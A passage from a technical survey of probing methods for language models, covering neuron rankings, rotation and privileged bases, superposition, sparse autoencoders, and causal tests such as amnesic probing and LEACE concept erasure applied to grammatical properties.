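The score of a selected set depends on the probe as well as on the neurons. In the usual procedure, a researcher uses a probe to rank the neurons and then judges the ranking by the same probe's accuracy on the top k. Antverg and Belinkov identify this as a pitfall, because it mixes the quality of the ranking with that of the probe. Here is an invented example:

| | Ranking from probe P | Ranking from probe Q |
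|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of probe P | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy of probe Q | 70% | 74% |

The full table shows that Q's ranking is better than P's by four points with either probe. But P is the stronger probe, so when each probe uses its own ranking, P scores 80% and Q scores 74%, which makes P's ranking seem better.

To separate the two factors, Antverg and Belinkov tested every ranking with every probe. They took vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, covering nine languages and 13 attributes. This gave 156 configurations of language, attribute and layer, though not every language marks every attribute. For each configuration, they ranked the neurons by linear probe weights, by the Gaussian probe's greedy search and by Probeless. They also reversed each ranking, so that the supposedly least informative neurons came first, and added a random order. They then trained a linear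 probe and a Gaussian probe on the first k neurons in each of the seven orders, for k up to 150.

The results fell into three patterns:

| Pattern | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard, in almost half of the configurations | Every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking |
| Gaussian probe ahead | Beyond a certain k, the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own ranking |
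| Linear probe ahead | The linear probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its own |

In the last two patterns, a probe given neurons deliberately chosen to be bad beat another probe given its supposedly best ones, so judging the rankings by those scores would lead to the wrong conclusion.

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian probe's lead largely to memorisation. The lead appeared in most part-of-speech configurations, and that task includes many function words, such as pronouns and determiners, whose labels a probe can memorise. On control tasks, the Gaussian probe was less selective than the linear one in every configuration once the set of neurons was large enough, whichever ranking they used. Both probes had the same neurons, so this difference must come from the probes and not from how easily the vectors identify a word.

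The linear probe was more accurate where few or none of the informative neurons were Gaussian. In those cases, the Gaussian probe's accuracy stalled or fell as neurons were added, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Overall, the Gaussian probe was still more accurate on small sets. It did significantly better than the linear probe for six of the seven orders with 10 neurons, and for five with 50 or 150 neurons.

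Neuron rankings still carry some information despite this criticism. Across the configurations as a whole, both probes did significantly better with each ranking than with the random order, and better with the random order than with a reversed ranking. All three methods therefore tend to place informative neurons above uninformative ones, even though none finds the best possible order. In every configuration, their top 100 neurons also had more members in common than the about 1.7 expected from three random sets of 100 out of 768.

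However, agreement between methods is limited evidence. Fan and colleagues had no benchmark of correct neuron rankings, so they used ideas from voting theory to score each method by how well the neurons it selected matched those selected by the others. This score favours methods with similar assumptions, such as Probeless and linear weights, which would agree even if both missed the same useful neurons. Testing each ranking with each probe is more direct and takes little extra work once the rankings exist.

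### Checks for a claim about location

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that 50 of BERT's 768 neurons encode tense. These checks address the main ways in which the claim could fail:

| Check | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Train a new probe on the 50 neurons and test it on words that played no part in the selection | It does much worse than a probe on the full vector, or no better than a word lookup |
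| Train a new probe on the other 718 neurons | It does about as well as one on the full vector, so the 50 are not necessary |
| Train probes on many random sets of 50 from the same layer | Many of them match the selected set |
| Remove the 50 neurons and search again | The second set does as well as the first |
| Use another kind of probe, and reverse the ranking | The selected neurons lose their lead |
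| Give the same neurons a control task | The probe learns random labels almost as well |
| Repeat the selection on different sentences | Most of the selected neurons change |

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. By the formula used earlier for untrained models, a selected set that beats all 30 random sets has a p-value of 1/31, or 3.2%. With 250 random sets, the p-value can be as low as 0.4%. No experiment of this kind can establish that the selected set is unique, because there are about 10^79 possible sets of 50 neurons, and a single equally good one would refute uniqueness.

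Necessity is easier to test because it takes only one more probe, trained on the neurons the search left out. Dalvi and colleagues, Antverg and Belinkov, Wang and colleagues, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues do not report this test for their selected sets. Their evidence on necessity is indirect: how well bottom-ranked or random neurons perform in place of the selected ones.

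## Neurons, directions and learned features as units of analysis

A count of neurons depends on the axes used to describe the vectors. Rotating all the vectors together preserves the distances between them but changes their coordinates.

In an invented example, past tense has the label +1, present tense has −1, and the two are equally common. Each verb has a vector with two coordinates. The first, x₁, is the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, x₂, is pure noise with a standard deviation of 3. A probe that reads only the sign of x₁ fails when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it is right 97.7% of the time. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

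u = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

Each new coordinate contains the label at a strength of 0.71, along with noise that has a standard deviation of √((0.25 + 9)/2), or 2.15. Alone, either one predicts tense with only 63% accuracy. But u + v equals √2 x₁, so a linear probe that adds them cancels the large noise and is again 97.7% accurate:

| Coordinates available | Original vectors | Rotated vectors |
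|---|---|---|
| Best one | 97.7%, 0.91 bits | 63%, 0.07 bits |
| Both | 97.7%, 0.91 bits | 97.7%, 0.91 bits |

Applying any rotation to the vectors leaves the extrinsic results of linear probes unchanged, because the probe's weights can rotate with the vectors. This holds even with an L2 penalty, since rotation does not change the length of the weight vector. But rotation can change whether information is focal or dispersed, as with tense, which is focal in the original vectors and dispersed in the rotated ones. In a vector with 768 coordinates, a random rotation would spread a single neuron's value over all of them, with roughly 1/√768, or 3.6%, of its size in each.

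Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices. If R is a rotation, a researcher can replace each vector h with Rh, each reading matrix W with WRᵀ and each writing matrix V with RV. Every layer then receives the same input as before, because WRᵀRh = Wh, so the model's output does not change. Training could in principle have produced this rotated model instead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) extends the result from rotations to any invertible change of axes in an idealised residual network, and shows that no coordinate of the new network has to match a coordinate of the old one.

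### Privileged coordinates

The usual reply is that some coordinates are privileged, meaning that the model's computation or training treats them differently from other directions. The clearest example is the hidden units of an MLP, which apply a nonlinear function to each value separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating these units would therefore change what the model computes, although reordering them would not. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses "neuron" only for such units and calls the coordinates of other vectors "units" or "dimensions".

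No such function acts directly on the residual stream. The main operation on it that depends on the choice of axes is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average over the coordinates and rescales each coordinate separately. Yet Elhage and colleagues found that the coordinates of a trained residual stream differed from random directions. In a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached values above 6 in magnitude. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher when extreme values are common. A feature that points in a random direction contributes roughly Gaussian values to the coordinates, so without privileged axes the kurtosis within a vector should be about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the vectors.

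They then looked for the cause of the outliers by elimination. The outliers remained when they replaced layer normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating this modified model after training barely affected its loss, so rounding errors were an unlikely explanation. They also trained a model in which each layer used its own random rotation. The outliers almost disappeared, but the model performed as well as the original, so it did not need privileged axes to work.

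Their remaining candidate for the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one number, so it has no preferred axes. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. A 12-million-parameter model developed outlier coordinates under Adam but had no privileged residual axes under stochastic gradient descent.

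None of this shows that a privileged coordinate has a linguistic meaning. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested that more directly in 12 models from six families. For each dimension of a target, such as a linguistic label or a neuron in another model, they found the one coordinate that correlated with it most strongly on training sentences. They measured the correlation on held-out sentences, then repeated the procedure on rotated vectors:

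| Target | Original coordinates | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in other models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Human brain responses, experiment 2 | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Human brain responses, experiment 3 | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original coordinates aligned better than randomly rotated ones in all 12 model pairs and, in both brain experiments, for all 12 models. Rotation also reduced alignment with labels for morphology, syntax and word meaning. But a rotation chosen to maximise alignment did better than the original coordinates, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". The original coordinates' advantage over random directions was small, since random directions kept more than nine tenths of the alignment between models.

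The rotation argument thus matters more for studies of residual-stream coordinates than for studies of MLP units, whose axes the model itself fixes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues and Stańczak and colleagues counted coordinates of BERT's final layer, which belong to the residual stream, while Gurnee and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues studied MLP units. A study of residual coordinates can include a rotation as a control. If 35 coordinates selected after a random rotation predict tense as well as the 35 selected from the original axes, the count reflects the overall spread of the vectors and not a special role for those axes. The researcher has to repeat the selection after each rotation, because the original selection has no meaning on the new axes.

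### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Outliers complicate this control. In the two-coordinate example, x₂ has 88% of the total variance but no information about tense. Rotation spreads its noise to both coordinates, so neither predicts tense as well as x₁ did. An outlier dimension in a real model could add noise to hundreds of coordinates in the same way. The rotated coordinates would then predict grammar worse, even if grammar was never aligned with the model's original axes. Removing the outliers before rotating would distinguish the effect of their noise from the effect of losing that alignment.

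The most extreme outliers are massive activations, very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace them to early MLPs and connect them to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention largely regardless of their content. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced this share from 97% to 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it was still 99.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

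A linear probe can give a high-variance direction a weight near zero if it is unrelated to the property being probed, so the direction need not reduce the probe's accuracy. Ranking neurons by the unscaled difference between their class means is more vulnerable to outliers. Suppose an outlier coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and no relation to tense. With 1,000 words per tense, its averages for the two tenses would typically differ by about 45 by chance, enough to rank it above informative neurons with ordinary values. Variance is an equally poor guide to which directions matter for grammar.

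### More features than dimensions

Even the best rotation may not give every property its own axis. Under the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to one another.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0)

b = (−0.5, 0.87)

c = (−0.5, −0.87)

A probe for the first feature takes the dot product of the vector with a. The result is 1 when only that feature is active and −0.5 when only one of the others is, so the probe distinguishes the first feature from the other two. But every feature affects the first coordinate, and rotating the two axes cannot give each of the three features its own axis. When all three features are active, their directions sum to (0, 0), so the vector is the same as when no feature is active.

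Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.036. If 20 unrelated features were active at full strength, their combined interference with another feature would typically be about 0.16, so a probe could still recognise a feature with a value of 1. Thousands of such directions could fit into the space.

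Superposition explains why one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. De Varda and colleagues point out that these mixed responses do not prove the axes are arbitrary, because a neuron can respond to many features and still be more selective for one of them than a random direction would be. Even when the axes are privileged, a neuron may respond to more than one feature, as Gurnee and colleagues showed with MLP neurons for "social security".

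### Directions as units

A researcher can avoid depending on the choice of axes by looking for the direction that encodes a property. In the two-coordinate example, the average past-tense vector minus the average present-tense vector is (2, 0). After the rotation, this difference is (1.41, 1.41), which is the same direction relative to the data. Classifying tense by projecting onto it is 97.7% accurate both before and after the rotation.

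However, a linear probe for two labels always uses a single direction, that of its weight vector. A linear probe for K labels needs at most K − 1 directions. The statement that a property "lies along one direction" may therefore only restate the probe's design. It becomes a claim about the model's organisation if a direction found with one set of examples also works on quite different ones.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, a July 2026 study by Jane Li and Najoung Kim, tested this for grammaticality in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They took vectors from the final hidden layer, usually at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence, and subtracted the average vector for that token so that its identity could not help the probe. For grammatical sentences with mean μ₁ and ungrammatical ones with mean μ₀, the probe is

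θ = μ₁ − μ₀

p(grammatical | x) = σ(θᵀx)

The function σ converts the score into a probability, and the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if its score is positive. They fitted each probe to 1,600 sentences and repeated this on 100 random samples. A probe succeeded on a dataset if its average accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points.

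Li and Kim first took training sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and tested the direction on 67 BLiMP datasets, each covering a different grammatical contrast. The direction succeeded on 9 datasets (13.4%) in the smallest model and on at least 27 in every other model. The highest count was 63 (94.0%), in Qwen3-14B.

They then trained on one BLiMP dataset at a time and tested on the others, using 40 datasets in which annotators had marked the word where the error becomes clear, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Probes failed on the token before the marked word, as they should, because the sentence could still have continued grammatically. They succeeded at the marked word and at the end of the sentence. Leaving out pairs of datasets about the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy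 was still 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so the shared direction does not account for everything the models represent about each error.

#### Separating grammar from correlated properties

Ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, so the direction might track probability. To test this, Li and Kim trained probes on the most probable ungrammatical sentences and the least probable grammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule from this sample, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

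Acceptability was harder to separate. People judge a sentence less acceptable if it is implausible or strange, even when its grammar is correct. Directions for properties such as plausibility, truth and emotional arousal succeeded on 11.5% of the grammaticality datasets, and grammaticality directions succeeded on 11.2% of the datasets for those properties. The success rate between grammaticality datasets was 55.9%. There is some overlap, then, and the researchers measured its importance by subtracting from θ its component along the other property's direction φ:

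θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ)/(φ·φ)] φ

If θ were (4, 3) and φ were (0, 1), θ′ would be (4, 0), and the probe could no longer use the second coordinate. Success and accuracy stayed essentially the same after this correction. When the researchers instead subtracted the average of 26 grammaticality directions learned from other datasets, the probes could no longer distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, so the subtraction can remove a shared signal when one exists. As with other controls for correlated cues, the result covers only the properties the researchers measured.

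Directions trained on English were also applied to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin in the five models with the strongest signals. Compared with directions trained on the same language, their success rate was only slightly lower in the two Llama models but much lower in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. The grammaticality direction thus appears to work across languages in some models but much less well in others.

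The direction transfers widely but separates sentences weakly. In those five models, successful probes trained and tested on the same language averaged 66.6% accuracy in English and 61.4% in the other languages, where guessing gives 50%. One reason is that a difference of means, unlike logistic regression, cannot use one coordinate to subtract the noise in another. Li and Kim also used the final layer throughout, without searching for the best one. Their evidence for a shared direction comes from the transfer and does not depend on high accuracy.

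Some properties may need a subspace, the set of all linear combinations of several directions. One example is the parse tree, which the structural probe recovers from a subspace. Rotation doesn't change the number of dimensions in a subspace, so "focal" can also mean that a property needs few directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find directions for properties that a researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions without labels, and it can learn more directions than the vector has dimensions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

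h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|h_j|

The encoder W_E turns the model's vector x into a longer vector h, whose entries are called latents. The decoder W_D rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per latent. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active latents, so that only a few are nonzero for any one word. An SAE could use the three features a, b and c from the superposition example as the directions for three latents. The vector (1, 0) would then produce scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU would leave only the first latent active.

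Rotating the vectors does not change the SAE's loss if the learned directions rotate with them, so the latents can keep the same values. Unlike residual coordinates, the latents therefore depend on how the SAE was trained rather than on the choice of axes.

#### k-sparse probing

Researchers can apply dimension selection to latents as well as neurons. In k-sparse probing, they choose the k latents whose average activity differs most between two classes and train a linear probe on those alone. If the probe needs only one latent to predict the property accurately, the SAE has isolated that property.

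Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Their tests included 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, product reviews, news topics, and natural and programming languages. In Gemma-2-2B, probes on the most informative residual coordinates scored 0.65, and all the SAEs did significantly better. This supports the view that residual coordinates are poor units for such properties, but the differences between SAE designs were small and noisy.

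Outperforming individual coordinates is weak evidence that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features improve probing, since an ordinary probe can use the whole vector. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they used validation data to select the best ordinary method, then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. In Gemma-2-9B, they selected an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement when training data was scarce or the classes were unequal in size. In a direct comparison, SAE probes were no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

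The comparison also depended on the strength of the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. On a sample of 60 tasks, SAE probes that combined latents from all tokens beat ordinary probes that used only the last token 19.6% of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues allowed the ordinary probes to combine tokens too, the SAE probes won 8.7% of the time.

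Latents with a lower score can still be useful for intrinsic probing, because they can show what a probe relies on. One latent predicted whether an English sentence contained "living room" with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. The area was only 0.64 on French translations, so the latent tracked the English phrase more than its meaning. Another latent fired on ungrammatical text and scored 0.76 on CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists had labelled as acceptable or not. Many sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the disputed sentences, this single latent matched the vote better than a probe with 128 latents, which did better than logistic regression. However, logistic regression could also identify suspect labels, so finding them did not require an SAE.

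In *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues ran the same 113 tasks on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, with six kinds of SAE and a new method of their own. The area under the ROC curve was 0.67 to 0.75 with one latent and 0.74 to 0.80 with five. The single best latent therefore misses some of the information about a typical property in this collection, whichever method produces the latents.

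#### How stable the features are

Unlike neurons, which are part of the trained model, latents come from a second round of training, and another run may not find the same ones. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that SAEs trained on the same Llama-3-8B data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. Choi and colleagues' new method computes the latents for each vector by optimisation instead of with an encoder. It improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for the learned directions and 35.9% for the latents' values, relative to the average of the six SAEs, but its probing scores on the language tasks were no better. A method can therefore get a high k-sparse score even if its features vary from run to run.

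Massive activations cause some of this instability. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

If the dominant direction is (1, 0) and the vector to rebuild is also (1, 0), one feature along that direction can rebuild it. So can two features at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activity of 0.83, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing either feature leaves an error of 0.67 in the second coordinate, so both look important, although another run could have found a different pair. The pair has a total activity of 1.67, compared with 1 for the single feature, so a penalty on activity favours the single feature. Delisle and Tan used SAEs that limit how many latents are active but not how large their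 activities are. When they added a penalty on size, the proportion of the top 50 latents that recurred in GPT-2 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%.

The dominant direction also inflates explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. A property that an SAE seems to lack may therefore be in the part it failed to reconstruct. Training the SAE without the dominant direction and adding it back afterwards made the top features far more reproducible. On the four text-classification tasks tested, this changed sparse probing accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so for these tasks the dominant direction distorted rankings of features by the effect of removing them much more than it distorted probing.

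#### What a count of latents measures

The number of latents a property needs also depends on how the SAE divides features under its sparsity penalty. If one feature implies another, the SAE can activate fewer latents by merging them, which Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption. For example, "children" is always plural, so a latent for "children" could include the plural direction and leave the general plural latent inactive. A 1-sparse probe for number would then misclassify "children", even though the model's vector encodes that it is plural.

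Larger SAEs can also split one broad feature into several narrow ones. In *SAEBench*, absorption got worse with size for nearly every design. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together, was the exception and got only slightly worse. A property may therefore look more dispersed in an SAE with 65,000 latents than in one with 4,000 trained on the same model.

Grammar may fit the sparsity assumption less well than rare topics do, because almost every word has a part of speech. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. In early layers of Gemma 2 2B, many of these latents distinguished nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". A word's group predicted whether such a latent was active, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8. Narrower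 classes, such as verbs alone, predicted this less well.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are an artefact by removing the subspace these latents span from the model's vectors and training a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the vectors. Many dense latents came in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE used two latents to represent both directions along one line, and counting latents would count that line twice. The researchers could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found.

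### Properties without a linear arrangement

Analyses that use directions or SAEs rely on the assumption that the model adds features together along straight lines. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts may instead follow curved shapes, which their method does not address.

A model might place the twelve months at equal intervals around a circle in two dimensions. A linear probe could identify every month, because each is the furthest point in its own direction, but its perfect accuracy would not reveal the circle. A single direction would not distinguish months on opposite sides of the circle that project to the same point, and an SAE might assign separate latents to different arcs. To detect the shape, a researcher would have to examine the distances between months, for example by checking whether December is as close to January as June is to July.

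Nor does rotation always make an arrangement harder to find. In the earlier case that defeated greedy search, a verb was past when the product of two neurons, x₁ and x₂, was positive, and neither was informative alone. After a 45-degree rotation,

2x₁x₂ = v² − u²

so a verb is past whenever v is larger in size than u. Either coordinate alone now gives 0.28 bits, and a probe that uses its size is right 75% of the time. A greedy search with such a probe would select both coordinates before any weakly informative neurons. A linear probe would still find nothing.

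### What structure means for each unit

Focal and dispersed are therefore incomplete descriptions until a researcher names the unit:

| Unit | Meaning of "focal" | Effect of rotating the vectors | Other choices that affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinate | A few coordinates predict the property | The count can change | Scaling and treatment of outliers |
| MLP neuron | A few neurons predict it | The model would compute something else | How the probe handles shared neurons |
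| Direction or subspace | A few directions predict it | The directions rotate and their number stays the same | The probe and the examples used to fit it |
| SAE latent | A few latents predict it | None in principle | Size of the SAE, penalty and random seed |
| Curved arrangement | The property follows a shape with few dimensions | The shape stays the same | The kinds of shape considered |

The rotated vectors described at the start encode tense in two coordinates but along only one direction. Both counts are correct, but rotating the model can change the number of coordinates, while the number of directions stays the same.

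## Encoded information and used information

Suppose one neuron's value is high for every past-tense verb and low for every present-tense verb, but every later layer multiplies that value by zero. A probe would predict tense perfectly from this neuron, and dimension selection would rank it first, yet changing its value would never change the model's output. Neither extrinsic nor intrinsic probing can detect that the model doesn't use the neuron, because a probe is given only the stored vectors.

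In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it, and "spurious" if a probe can read it but the model does not rely on it. A model can use a property only if it can be extracted from the model's vectors, but the model may not use every property that can be extracted. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene by changing a vector inside the running model and observing the output.

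### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help to tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs of any tense. They then probed both sets of networks for the tense of new sentences, and did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

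The table shows probe accuracy for an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%. The first two columns of results are for networks that started from pretrained word vectors, and the last two are for networks that started from random ones:

| Property | Pretrained, property varies | Pretrained, property constant | Random, property varies | Random, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
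| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Whether the property varied in the training data made almost no difference to the probe's scores. The probe's training and test sentences had different key words, so memorised words cannot explain these scores. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, which contained it before the network was trained on the inference task. But even when networks started from random word vectors, the probe detected the properties better than chance.

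The data was not perfectly uniform, because the rules that Ravichander and colleagues used to identify tense agreed with the probing labels only 89% of the time. The researchers avoided this problem with an artificial task in which networks had to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" started with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. When they made the network's vectors smaller, accuracy on the task stayed the same but the "c" became harder to detect. A network whose vectors are larger than the task requires may therefore retain features of its input only because nothing in training removes them.

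### Amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, removing the property from its vectors should make its predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, built a test on this idea and applied it to BERT:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors at one layer.
2. Subtract from each vector *h* its component along the probe's weight vector θ, which leaves h′ = h − [(θ·h)/(θ·θ)] θ. The probe now computes the same score for every word.
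3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Feed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Repeat step 4 after removing equally many random directions, since any large change to the vectors could do damage.

Steps 1 to 3 are an existing method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a property with more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

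In the main experiment, they altered BERT's final vectors, so only the layer that turns vectors into word predictions came afterwards. BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its normal accuracy was 94%:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction, random removal | Word prediction, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
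| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did much more damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was between −0.1 and 0.1. With only six properties, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.89 to be significant, so the experiment cannot rule out a moderate relationship. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property if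 a probe could extract it easily. Probe accuracy may therefore give some indication of whether a model uses a property, but the phrase-boundary result shows that it is not a reliable one.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses dependency labels, but their evidence for this is weak. Removing 738 of a vector's 768 directions destroys most of it whichever directions are chosen, and removing random directions had nearly the same effect. To check whether the removal had also destroyed other information, the researchers gave the model each word's correct label as 32 extra numbers and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels must have removed other information too.

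The results were different when BERT had to predict a hidden word, as it did in training. Its normal accuracy on this task was 57%. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy to 33%, compared with 55% for random removal. For dependency labels, both kinds of removal lowered it to 4.7%, which gives no evidence that BERT uses the labels. Removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy most for words with a grammatical function. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and", and "final" instead of "a".

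The layer where a property is easiest to extract may also differ from the layer where removing it harms performance most. When the words were visible, probes could predict part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, where performance fell by 41 points. Tenney and colleagues had used probes to locate part-of-speech information mostly in the early layers.

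### Exact linear erasure

INLP often removes far more directions than are needed to erase a property. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which removes linear information exactly and in one step. The method rests on a theorem that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average vector is the same for every label. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the cross-entropy that most probes minimise.

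One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear probe's average score for past-tense verbs depends only on their average vector, and the same is true for present-tense verbs. If the two tenses have the same average vector, they therefore get the same average score. With a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average, so the probe does at least as well by giving every verb that average score.

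Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all vectors. W rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance, P keeps only the part correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

A small example shows the difference from INLP. Let *t* be +1 for past tense and −1 for present. Let *n* be something unrelated to tense that the model also needs, such as how common the word is, with an average of 0. A verb's vector is (t + n, n). The best linear probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1):

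| Step | Vector |
|---|---|
| Original | (t + n, n) |
| INLP, first round | (t/2 + n, t/2 + n) |
| INLP, second round | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (n, n) |

After one round of INLP, tense can still be partly read from the sum *t*/2 + *n*. A second round removes the remaining tense information but also deletes *n*. LEACE subtracts *t* from the first coordinate and leaves *n* untouched.

The same contrast appeared when *LEACE* repeated the amnesic experiment on BERT with 18 parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds and a probe could still do better than guessing. The results also differed on where BERT uses parts of speech, with the damage peaking at layer 11 for LEACE and at layer 6 for INLP. INLP's result is much harder to attribute to parts of speech because INLP had removed nearly half of the vector's dimensions.

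Because LEACE does so little damage, a researcher can apply it at every layer in turn, which would reduce a model's output to gibberish with INLP. The next table gives the resulting prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older erasure method that does not adjust for correlations between features. The last column is the loss from predicting tokens by their frequency alone, without any context:

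| Model | Unaltered | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing random directions hardly affects the loss, so these models depend heavily on the directions that carry part-of-speech information. The extent of that dependence is less clear, because SAL raised the loss of LLaMA 7B about two and a half times as much as LEACE did. In three of the four Pythia models tested, including both in the table, even LEACE made predictions worse than they would be if the model ignored the context. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not do that, so the edits probably disrupted other computations too.

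### Changing selected neurons

Erasure removes directions, so it does not test whether a model uses the particular neurons that an intrinsic study selects. Antverg and Belinkov tested this in multilingual BERT with the rankings from linear weights, the Gaussian probe and Probeless. They either set the top *k* neurons to zero or shifted them towards the average for another value. To change a word from value *z* to value *z′*, they replaced each selected neuron *d* with

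h_d + α_d [q_d(z′) − q_d(z)]

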